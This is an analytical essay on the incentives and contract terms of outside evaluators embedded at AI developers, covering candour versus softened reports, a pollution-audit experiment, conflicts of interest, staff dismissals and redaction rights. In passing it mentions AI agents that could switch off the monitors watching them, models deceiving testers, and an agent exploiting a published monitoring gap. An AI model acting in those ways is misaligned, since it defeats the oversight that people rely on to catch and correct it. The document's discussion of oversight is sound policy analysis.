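An evaluator who finds that a company made a dangerous decision has to choose how plainly to say so. The evaluator could write that the company's monitoring would miss most serious misconduct by its agents, or soften this to say that the monitoring would benefit from wider coverage. Both statements could be true, but only the first is likely to trouble the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report wonders, "Is my business going to dry up?"

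### When candour pays

A candid evaluator risks losing the developer's goodwill, and with it future access or fees. If these are worth V to the evaluator, and candour raises the chance of losing them by q, the expected loss from candour is q × V.

An evaluator who softens the report risks exposure, perhaps because the danger it played down later causes an incident. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the softening, and R the damage to the evaluator if they do. The expected cost of softening is d × R. Candour therefore pays when:

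q × V < d × R

In this example with invented numbers, future access is worth 10 to the evaluator, candour adds a 50% chance of losing it, the chance of discovery is 10%, and the evaluator would lose 20 from discovery. The other rows each change one number.

| Situation | Cost of candour (q × V) | Cost of softening (d × R) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | Softening |
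| A guaranteed term cuts q to 0.05 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | Candour |
| A second team's checks raise d to 0.3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Candour |
| Other sources of work cut V to 3 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | Candour |

A guaranteed term stops the developer from ending a contract early because it dislikes a finding, but it protects the evaluator less as the end approaches, since the evaluator may want another contract. Transluce, for example, will write up its six-week pilot at OpenAI while hoping for a longer assessment in early 2027. METR has less reason to worry about renewal at Anthropic, which has promised a permanent arrangement, although the promise is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

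When evaluators work inside a company, softened findings tend to be hard to detect because few other people see the evidence. METR and Redwood, for example, published only a summary of their report on OpenAI's monitoring. Nothing suggests that they softened the summary, but readers couldn't have told if they had.

The model leaves out conscience. Many evaluators entered the field because they fear what AI could do, and they may report honestly even if they lose work as a result. The model also assumes that developers dislike candour. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims has some reason to keep an evaluator known for being blunt, since praise from a lenient one would do little to persuade the public. For such a developer, q could be close to zero, though it could rise if a finding threatened something the developer badly wants.

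### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors' incentives change. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do in financial accounting. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

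The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
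- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
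| Airborne particle readings that auditors reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit when the colleges measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors invented readings that made factories appear to just meet the standard. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though the 39% figure suggests that some auditors still understated pollution. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

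Factories under the new system also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom punished small excesses severely, but in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or had its utilities cut off, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

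The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditors but factories still choose them, factories can pick lenient ones. If auditors are paid well but nobody checks their work, they can still invent readings.

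In terms of the model, random assignment and central payment lowered q because a factory could no longer dismiss an auditor or withhold the fee. The repeat measurements raised d, and the bonus gave auditors more to lose from inaccurate reports.

### What would transfer to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that over a longer period the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors. Checking an evaluator's work is also harder in AI than in pollution audits, where a second team can measure the dust from a chimney again and compare the two numbers. Two honest evaluators can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether an agent was deceiving anyone, so a differing second opinion doesn't prove that the first evaluator softened its findings.

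Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms taking part in the first year, most of them able to do the same job. A random draw among AI evaluators could send a biology specialist to examine a monitoring system. The draw could be limited to evaluators qualified for the task, but some tasks may have only two or three. Frequent redrawing would also waste the months an evaluator spends learning a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when a client's books take a long time to learn, and the same reasoning applies to an AI developer's infrastructure.

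The largest difference is the regulator. Gujarat's factories could not refuse an audit without risking closure, whereas an AI developer under a voluntary scheme can leave if it dislikes its randomly assigned evaluator. Even if better incentives made every evaluator candid, developers might not improve as Gujarat's dirtiest factories did unless bad reports had consequences.

Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat a random 20% of an evaluator's tests and judgments, using the same records. Suppose the first evaluator has softened three findings, and the second team would recognise the softening in any finding it examined. The chance that it catches at least one is 1 - 0.8^3, or about 49%. In the earlier example, this would raise the expected loss from softening from 2 to almost 10, well above the loss from candour. The developer would have to share only a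 fraction of its secrets with the second team.

### Donations, fees and pooled funds

METR has tried to reduce its dependence on AI companies by refusing payment from them and their employees. It accepted no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in all of 2024.

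An evaluator that takes no fees from a developer can still pay its staff if it loses the developer's goodwill. But METR still needs access, and NPR reports that METR has been open about this. In one disclosure, METR said that working with unreleased models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". In the model, refusing fees reduces V, but not to zero.

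An evaluator whose donors are very worried about AI might lose support if it repeatedly reports that the risks are small. This would push it towards exaggerating the risks, which the model of softened reports doesn't cover. There is no evidence that this has happened to METR, which has several times agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low. An evaluator with many donors of different opinions would be less exposed to this pressure than one with a single large donor.

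Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as part of a field modelled on larger and better-established industries. Donations may be enough for a few organisations, but probably won't pay for permanent teams at every frontier developer. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It refuses any funding that depends on the results. This rules out the most direct kind of financial influence, but a company that dislikes the results can still choose another evaluator for its next assessment.

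### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the Accenture business that became its first embedded evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Faculty therefore examines whether Claude and its safeguards deserve businesses' trust while its parent company profits from that trust.

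Suppose, in the model, that the evaluation contract is worth 10 to Accenture and the joint business another 90. If Anthropic would respond to an embarrassing report by ending both, V is 100. Even with a guaranteed term that cuts q to 0.05, candour would cost Accenture 5 and softening the report only 2, so it would do better to soften. A guarantee for the evaluation alone does not protect the larger business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Following this rule would bring V back to 10 in the example.

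Accenture does have advantages. It can supply staff on a scale that METR, with fewer than 50 full-time employees, cannot. It also has many other clients who might leave if they learned that it had covered up a danger, which makes R larger. With R at 100 instead of 20, Accenture would lose 10 by softening, and candour would again be the better choice. But it is hard to know whether clients would react that strongly, and they would first have to find out about the cover-up.

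Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", and acknowledged that there was no settled system for paying independent evaluators. That is a fair reason for a temporary arrangement, but it would be more convincing if the companies had explained how they would keep the two businesses apart. According to NPR, their press releases didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

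In the long term, Anthropic thinks funding for external evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources". In a pooled system, each developer might pay into a fund according to its spending on computing power, and the fund would hire the evaluators. A developer could then no longer punish a candid evaluator by withholding its fee, but it could still withhold access unless the fund or a regulator also chose the evaluator and guaranteed its access. If the developers appointed the fund's managers, the managers might favour evaluators whom the whole industry found agreeable.

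Government funding avoids dependence on AI companies but exposes evaluators to politics. A government eager for its country's companies to win the AI race might cut the budget of an evaluator that kept finding problems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom nevertheless considers government oversight essential. He told CNBC that without it, evaluators who rely on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Fathom has promoted laws under which the government would license evaluators, and his warning supports that proposal.

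### Minimum conditions and bargaining power

Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they all refused the same bad terms. AEF-1, a voluntary standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, is a step in this direction. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" and includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

SecureBio's disclosure about Astra shows how such a standard can help readers. They could learn that SecureBio had only four business days and had cut the scope of its work, and could give its results less weight. But the standard did not get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

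Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If one evaluator turns down a four-day assessment, the developer can offer it to another. If every qualified evaluator turned it down, the developer would have to allow more time or release the model without an outside test. Some developers might well choose to release it, and the public would then know even less. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require external evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

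Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. Such a body would increase both d and R, because it would look for softened reports and could put an offender out of business. Disclosure alone is weaker, because readers learn that an evaluator has a reason to be lenient but not whether it was.

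### Capture without a bribe

Capture occurs when an overseer gradually comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. It can happen even if a company never threatens an evaluator's fees or access. An evaluator who eats lunch with the company's engineers for a year learns how hard they work and why they took shortcuts, and may start to find those shortcuts reasonable.

AI evaluators already have close ties to developers. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some employees of AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met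 during their careers. An evaluator without such ties might also lack the experience needed to find problems.

Leicht considers familiarity useful, since safety staff will talk more openly to people they know. He expects capture to be a much bigger problem while developers can choose whether to be evaluated. If the government required evaluation, evaluators could be more adversarial. He suggests rotating evaluators and adding more of them, but thinks they would still have blind spots and would themselves need government oversight.

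The Gujarat results give some reason for hope, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed, even though some psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. However, the Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each factory. Evaluators who spend months in a developer's offices have far more time to form loyalties, and changing their pay may do less to counteract them.

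*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluation became a flagship project of people worried about AI and ended up helping the AI companies. This could happen even if every evaluator is honest. Evaluators' work depends on developers continuing to build frontier models, so they may find it easier to recommend a better monitor than to say that nobody should build the next model. One reply is that better monitors have value whether or not development should stop, and that evaluators' findings can also supply evidence to those who want to stop it. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was bad publicity for OpenAI.

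### Why developers let evaluators in

A developer that accepts evaluators takes on costs and risks embarrassment, but it can gain customers' trust. A bank or hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records cannot easily check the developer's safeguards itself. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, it may not accept the developer's assurances either. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make it easier to use AI in such high-stakes work.

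OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would also want to know whether a serious incident might interrupt training or bring lawsuits. External evaluation could reassure them. But a company has the strongest reason to avoid bad news just before it sells shares, when a single finding could reduce the price, so it might press an evaluator who is due to report then to delay. Fixing the publication date well in advance would make this harder.

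Insurers have a better reason to want candid reports, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Suppose a policy would pay $500 million after a serious incident. If an evaluator's report convinces the insurer to lower its estimate of the yearly chance of an incident from 4% to 2%, the insurer's expected yearly loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. It could then lower the premium by up to $10 million, which might pay for the evaluation. If the report understated the risk, the insurer would bear the extra losses.

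This only works if insurers are willing to cover AI, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to the public sector to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurance also does little about the worst outcomes. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

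Developers may also accept evaluators to avoid measures they would like less. Leicht thinks that developers would start granting access if the White House simply declared that it wanted evaluators inside the companies, because they would fear being compelled otherwise. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would endanger its share sale by going to court. Voluntary access might also help a company argue that stricter rules are unnecessary. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported some legislation, including two Californian bills on independent verification, so avoiding laws is not their only reason for using voluntary evaluation.

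Most of these benefits come from others believing a review was thorough. If customers and investors cannot tell a deep assessment from a shallow one, a developer gets the same credit for either and has good reason to choose the shallow one. Insurers are more likely to ask for details, since they have money at stake and can refuse cover.

### Why employees stay silent

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records matter, but an employee who talks to them takes a personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Suppose an engineer will receive $1 million in shares if she stays. If she thinks that mentioning a problem to an evaluator carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected cost of speaking is $50,000. If she sees colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators and raises her estimate to 20%, the cost rises to $200,000. She may also fear losing friends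 or hurting her chances of finding other work in a small industry.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI reportedly fired two other researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Transformer also cites a report that the inquiry into Altman's brief removal as chief executive gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

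### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers give very different reasons.

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, published his account on 8 October. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in the post, which is reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI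 was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni similarly said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the firings "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

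OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns, said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They added that many of OpenAI's researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, and it did not specify what information the three had mishandled.

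OpenAI's account could be true. A company that gives outsiders access to its secrets must be able to enforce rules about who shares what, and being the contact for METR would not entitle an employee to send it anything he liked. OpenAI might also be unable to describe a leak without repeating some of the secret. But if Korbak and Balesni are right that OpenAI gave them no details, they had no way to answer the accusation, and their colleagues could not learn from it what they were allowed to share.

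Later events only partly support the researchers' fears. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but for a narrower assignment than METR had proposed. None of this establishes why OpenAI fired the researchers. Settling that would require an independent review of the messages they sent, the policies in force at the time and the records of OpenAI's investigation.

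Employees may be more afraid to talk, whichever account is correct. They know that two people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, and that both say the company gave those contacts as the reason. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Zvi also thinks the firings may have a chilling effect, on top of the limits OpenAI placed in November on sharing information with outside evaluators.

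Those restrictions may protect some employees. Someone on OpenAI's approved list can say the company authorised the conversation, which is a better defence than Korbak's argument that talking to METR was his job. But the list makes speaking riskier for everyone else, who may well include the engineer who disagreed with a manager's decision, because an unapproved conversation now looks like a breach of the rules.

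A developer could reduce the danger by telling all staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator, and by letting them ask about unclear cases without naming the evaluator or the subject of the concern. It could also agree to give specific reasons whenever it dismisses someone who has worked with evaluators, and to let a board committee review the evidence. The company could still fire someone for leaking its secrets, but it would have to show the committee evidence of the leak.

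## What evaluators may publish

Developers usually see a draft of an evaluator's report before it is published. The contract may give the developer a right to comment on the draft, correct errors, redact certain kinds of information, or approve publication. A company can describe any of these rights as "reviewing the report", but they allow it to hide very different amounts of information.

Suppose an evaluator studies how a company monitors its AI agents and writes in a draft report, "Monitoring is adequate. It does not yet cover agents that manage training runs or release new code."

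If the company has a right to comment, it can ask the evaluator to soften the second sentence or move it to an appendix, but the evaluator can refuse. The company can hide only what it persuades the evaluator to leave out, though it may succeed in persuading them. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said their drafting had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

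If a company has the right to correct errors, the evaluator must fix factual mistakes in the report. For example, if the report says the company's monitor doesn't cover training runs, but the company extended it to them the week before, the evaluator should check this and change the sentence. In principle, the company can't use this right to hide anything true, but it might call an unwelcome judgment an error or delay the report by disputing details. Charnock and colleagues suggest a time limit for corrections.

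A redaction right lets the company remove the kinds of information listed in the contract. The company might remove the second sentence because a hacker could use it to choose a target. The public would then read only that monitoring is adequate, which is more favourable than what the evaluator found. A company that can redact only customer data can hide very little, but one that can redact "any non-public information" can remove nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company.

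A company with a right of approval can stop the whole report, or withhold consent until the evaluator changes the conclusion. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post. An exit clause has much the same effect. Charnock and colleagues describe one that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment.

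### The October negotiations

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September 2026. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. One person said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

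Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

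Both replies still allow companies a good deal of control over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw an existing contract that lets a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a company can veto every confidential fact in a report, it hardly needs the right to approve the full text. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but informing the public isn't most contractors' job. Anthropic's caution about new evaluators is easier to defend, since they may misunderstand an unfamiliar system. However, a right to correct errors would resolve most misunderstandings without letting Anthropic suppress a report.

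In September, evaluators called for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and openness about both redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### What the agreements allow

The table compares those terms with others from 2026.

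| Assessment | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes SecureBio | Anything, by refusing approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's two higher tiers, with METR in the highest | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the text |
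| METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
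| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic can decide whether the public sees the review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider publication rights after this review, according to Reuters.

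METR's newer terms are much better, but they did not cover its first major publication after they were announced. METR released that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

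Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If Anthropic interprets its narrower right as allowing it to redact that information, a future study of the same subject might lose much of the same evidence.

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, one on whether training encourages subversion and one on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms that Zvi quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, even if a conclusion rests on it. The terms also forbid removing findings merely because they are unfavourable. This ban is useful, but a damaging finding will often contain confidential details, which would give OpenAI a permitted reason to request their removal. Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency",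 an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that a released model deceived its testers in 2% of cases and an internal one in 20%. It could publish only the first figure, and readers might well think the problem was small. The restriction may matter less for Transluce's main task, judging OpenAI's alignment tests, because it can often show that a test is faulty using a released model. It matters more if the tests catch a behavior in released models but miss it in a stronger internal one.

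The summer test of OpenAI's monitoring had the most restrictive terms on redactions. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their summary, though they expected more transparency in future. According to 4o4-ai, Anthropic received all 26 pages of findings from METR's first embedded test there, while only some of METR's own staff received a copy, and that copy was redacted. Most of the evaluator's colleagues therefore couldn't check his work.

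### Publishing what employees say

Apollo can publish information from OpenAI's employees only if it has independent proof or an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is true.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor for a weekend to speed up a training run. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's logs, and if it finds one, it has established for itself that the monitor was off. If the logs are missing, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account.

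The rule guards against mistakes and grudges, and an attestation puts the company on record. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it relied on Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions but could not publish them. An attestation would have let readers hold the company to those answers. The answers might still have been wrong, since Anthropic's first answer about its chain-of-thought training turned out to be doubtful when its staff looked further.

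However, the rule works badly for things that leave no record, such as a warning that a manager dismissed in a corridor. Only OpenAI can then make the fact publishable. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about things evaluators learn informally, Boise State Public Radio reports. But the company has little reason to provide one if the fact is embarrassing. If it declines, readers can't tell whether the claim was false, impossible to verify or merely unwelcome. The request may also reveal who talked, especially if only two or three people knew about the monitor. Apollo could protect its sources better by asking for attestations in batches, including some on routine matters.

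### Saying whether a redaction matters

Evaluators who cannot publish a passage may still be able to tell readers whether it was important. METR began its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

In the monitoring example, suppose the company redacts the sentence about training runs and new code. If the evaluator can't mention the redaction, readers will assume that "adequate" applies to all agents. If it can say only that the company made redactions, readers won't know whether the missing text was a password or a serious exception. If it can say that a redaction limits its conclusion about monitoring, readers will know not to rely on the word "adequate", though they still won't know how large the gap is.

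The evaluator could write a better conclusion: "Monitoring is adequate on most systems, but does not cover some agents with important permissions." This gives a hacker little information and readers a roughly accurate picture. If the company won't allow even that, the evaluator should drop the claim that monitoring is adequate, because keeping exceptions secret should never make a conclusion more favourable.

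An evaluator's statement about redactions depends on its judgment of what is important. METR said it noted redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it needs good relationships with the companies.

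METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful authors often do this, but an evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a company may be too quick to decide that a criticism is irrelevant. Readers can't learn of such a criticism from a statement about redactions, because the evaluator never wrote it down.

Still, this arrangement was better than the one for the post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve. The four companies could not block the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, for notice only, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

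In its November study of Anthropic, METR went further and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table is much more informative than a single sentence, because readers can see which conclusions have had supporting evidence removed. It does not solve the problem completely, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

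### What secrecy protects

McCandlish defended the November redactions on safety as well as business grounds. He argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and so worsen the risks that METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because an evaluator's report on dangerous acceleration could cause more of it.

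Secrecy can also prevent attacks. If an evaluator publishes a hole in a company's monitoring before the company has closed it, hackers can exploit it, and perhaps so could an AI agent that reads the report online. Secrecy may also help evaluators get honest answers, because staff who expect their doubts to be published may not write them down. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see, and that courts may compel the disclosure of documents once a company has shared them.

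These arguments mostly concern publication and are weaker reasons to keep information from the evaluators themselves. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its own staff (METR, 2026).

### What publication adds

Publication lets others check the evaluator's work. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts' opinions would have been especially valuable here,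 but the redactions prevented them from offering any. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Evaluators who can publish freely can also correct what a company tells the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

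Anthropic's public sentence was compatible with its central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

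METR could therefore tell the public something important that Anthropic had not made clear, even though METR could show little of its evidence. Anthropic could have prevented this if it had held a right of approval. The reasons for secrecy can justify removing details, but not controlling an evaluator's conclusions or its right to disagree with the company.

Many details also need to stay secret only for a while. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its monitoring and someone has tested the fix, hackers gain little from a description of the flaw. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include "responsible disclosure periods", which in cybersecurity give a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. A contract could give every security redaction an expiry date and require the company to explain any extension to the evaluator. Trade secrets would usually need longer, because a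 training method can remain valuable until competitors discover it.

### Reporting to a board or a regulator

A developer could also let evaluators send their full findings to a small group of people who must keep them confidential. Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore see results on internal-only models that Transluce may not publish. It can hear disputes about redactions as well as access.

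In the monitoring example, such a committee would learn exactly which agents the monitor missed and could ask managers when they would fix this, without revealing anything to competitors or hackers. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment and may depend on the same managers to explain technical findings. The public also wouldn't know whether the committee had read the report carefully or acted on it.

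A regulator would be more independent, and could compare several companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that in particularly serious or unresolved cases, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would define which cases qualify, who receives the report and what stays redacted. They also want contracts to preserve evaluators' legal rights as whistleblowers, in case the agreed route fails. But developers may be less willing to admit evaluators voluntarily if a finding could start a government investigation. A government might also leak the material, or use it to help a favoured company.

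Confidential reports can alert people with the authority to fix a problem, but they don't help a hospital decide whether to trust the company's agents, or warn another developer that its own monitor may have the same gap. Charnock and colleagues therefore also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want the developer to publish how it plans to carry out each recommendation it accepts and why it rejects any important one. The public report could state when the evaluator sent a fuller version to the board or regulator and whether any serious concern remained unresolved. If the monitor still missed some agents three months later, the next report could disclose that without naming them.

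## How much power an evaluator could have over a decision

Suppose an evaluator discovers on a Monday that a company's agents can switch off the monitor that watches them, and the company plans to give these agents to all its engineers on Friday. The evaluator's options before then depend on its powers under its contract or the law. The table lists eight such powers, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the evaluator can do before Friday | Who can override it, and how |
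|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch the preparations and record them | Managers can carry on, because the evaluator has no say |
| Advise | Report the flaw and recommend a delay | The manager in charge can ignore the advice |
| Publish | Warn the public, leaving out confidential details | Managers can launch anyway and put up with the criticism |
| Require a written answer | Make a named executive accept the recommendation or give reasons for rejecting it | The executive can reject it in writing |
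| Escalate to the board | Take the concern to the directors or one of their committees | The directors can side with the managers |
| Escalate to government | Send the finding to an official | The official can decline to act or may lack the legal power, and the company can challenge an order in court |
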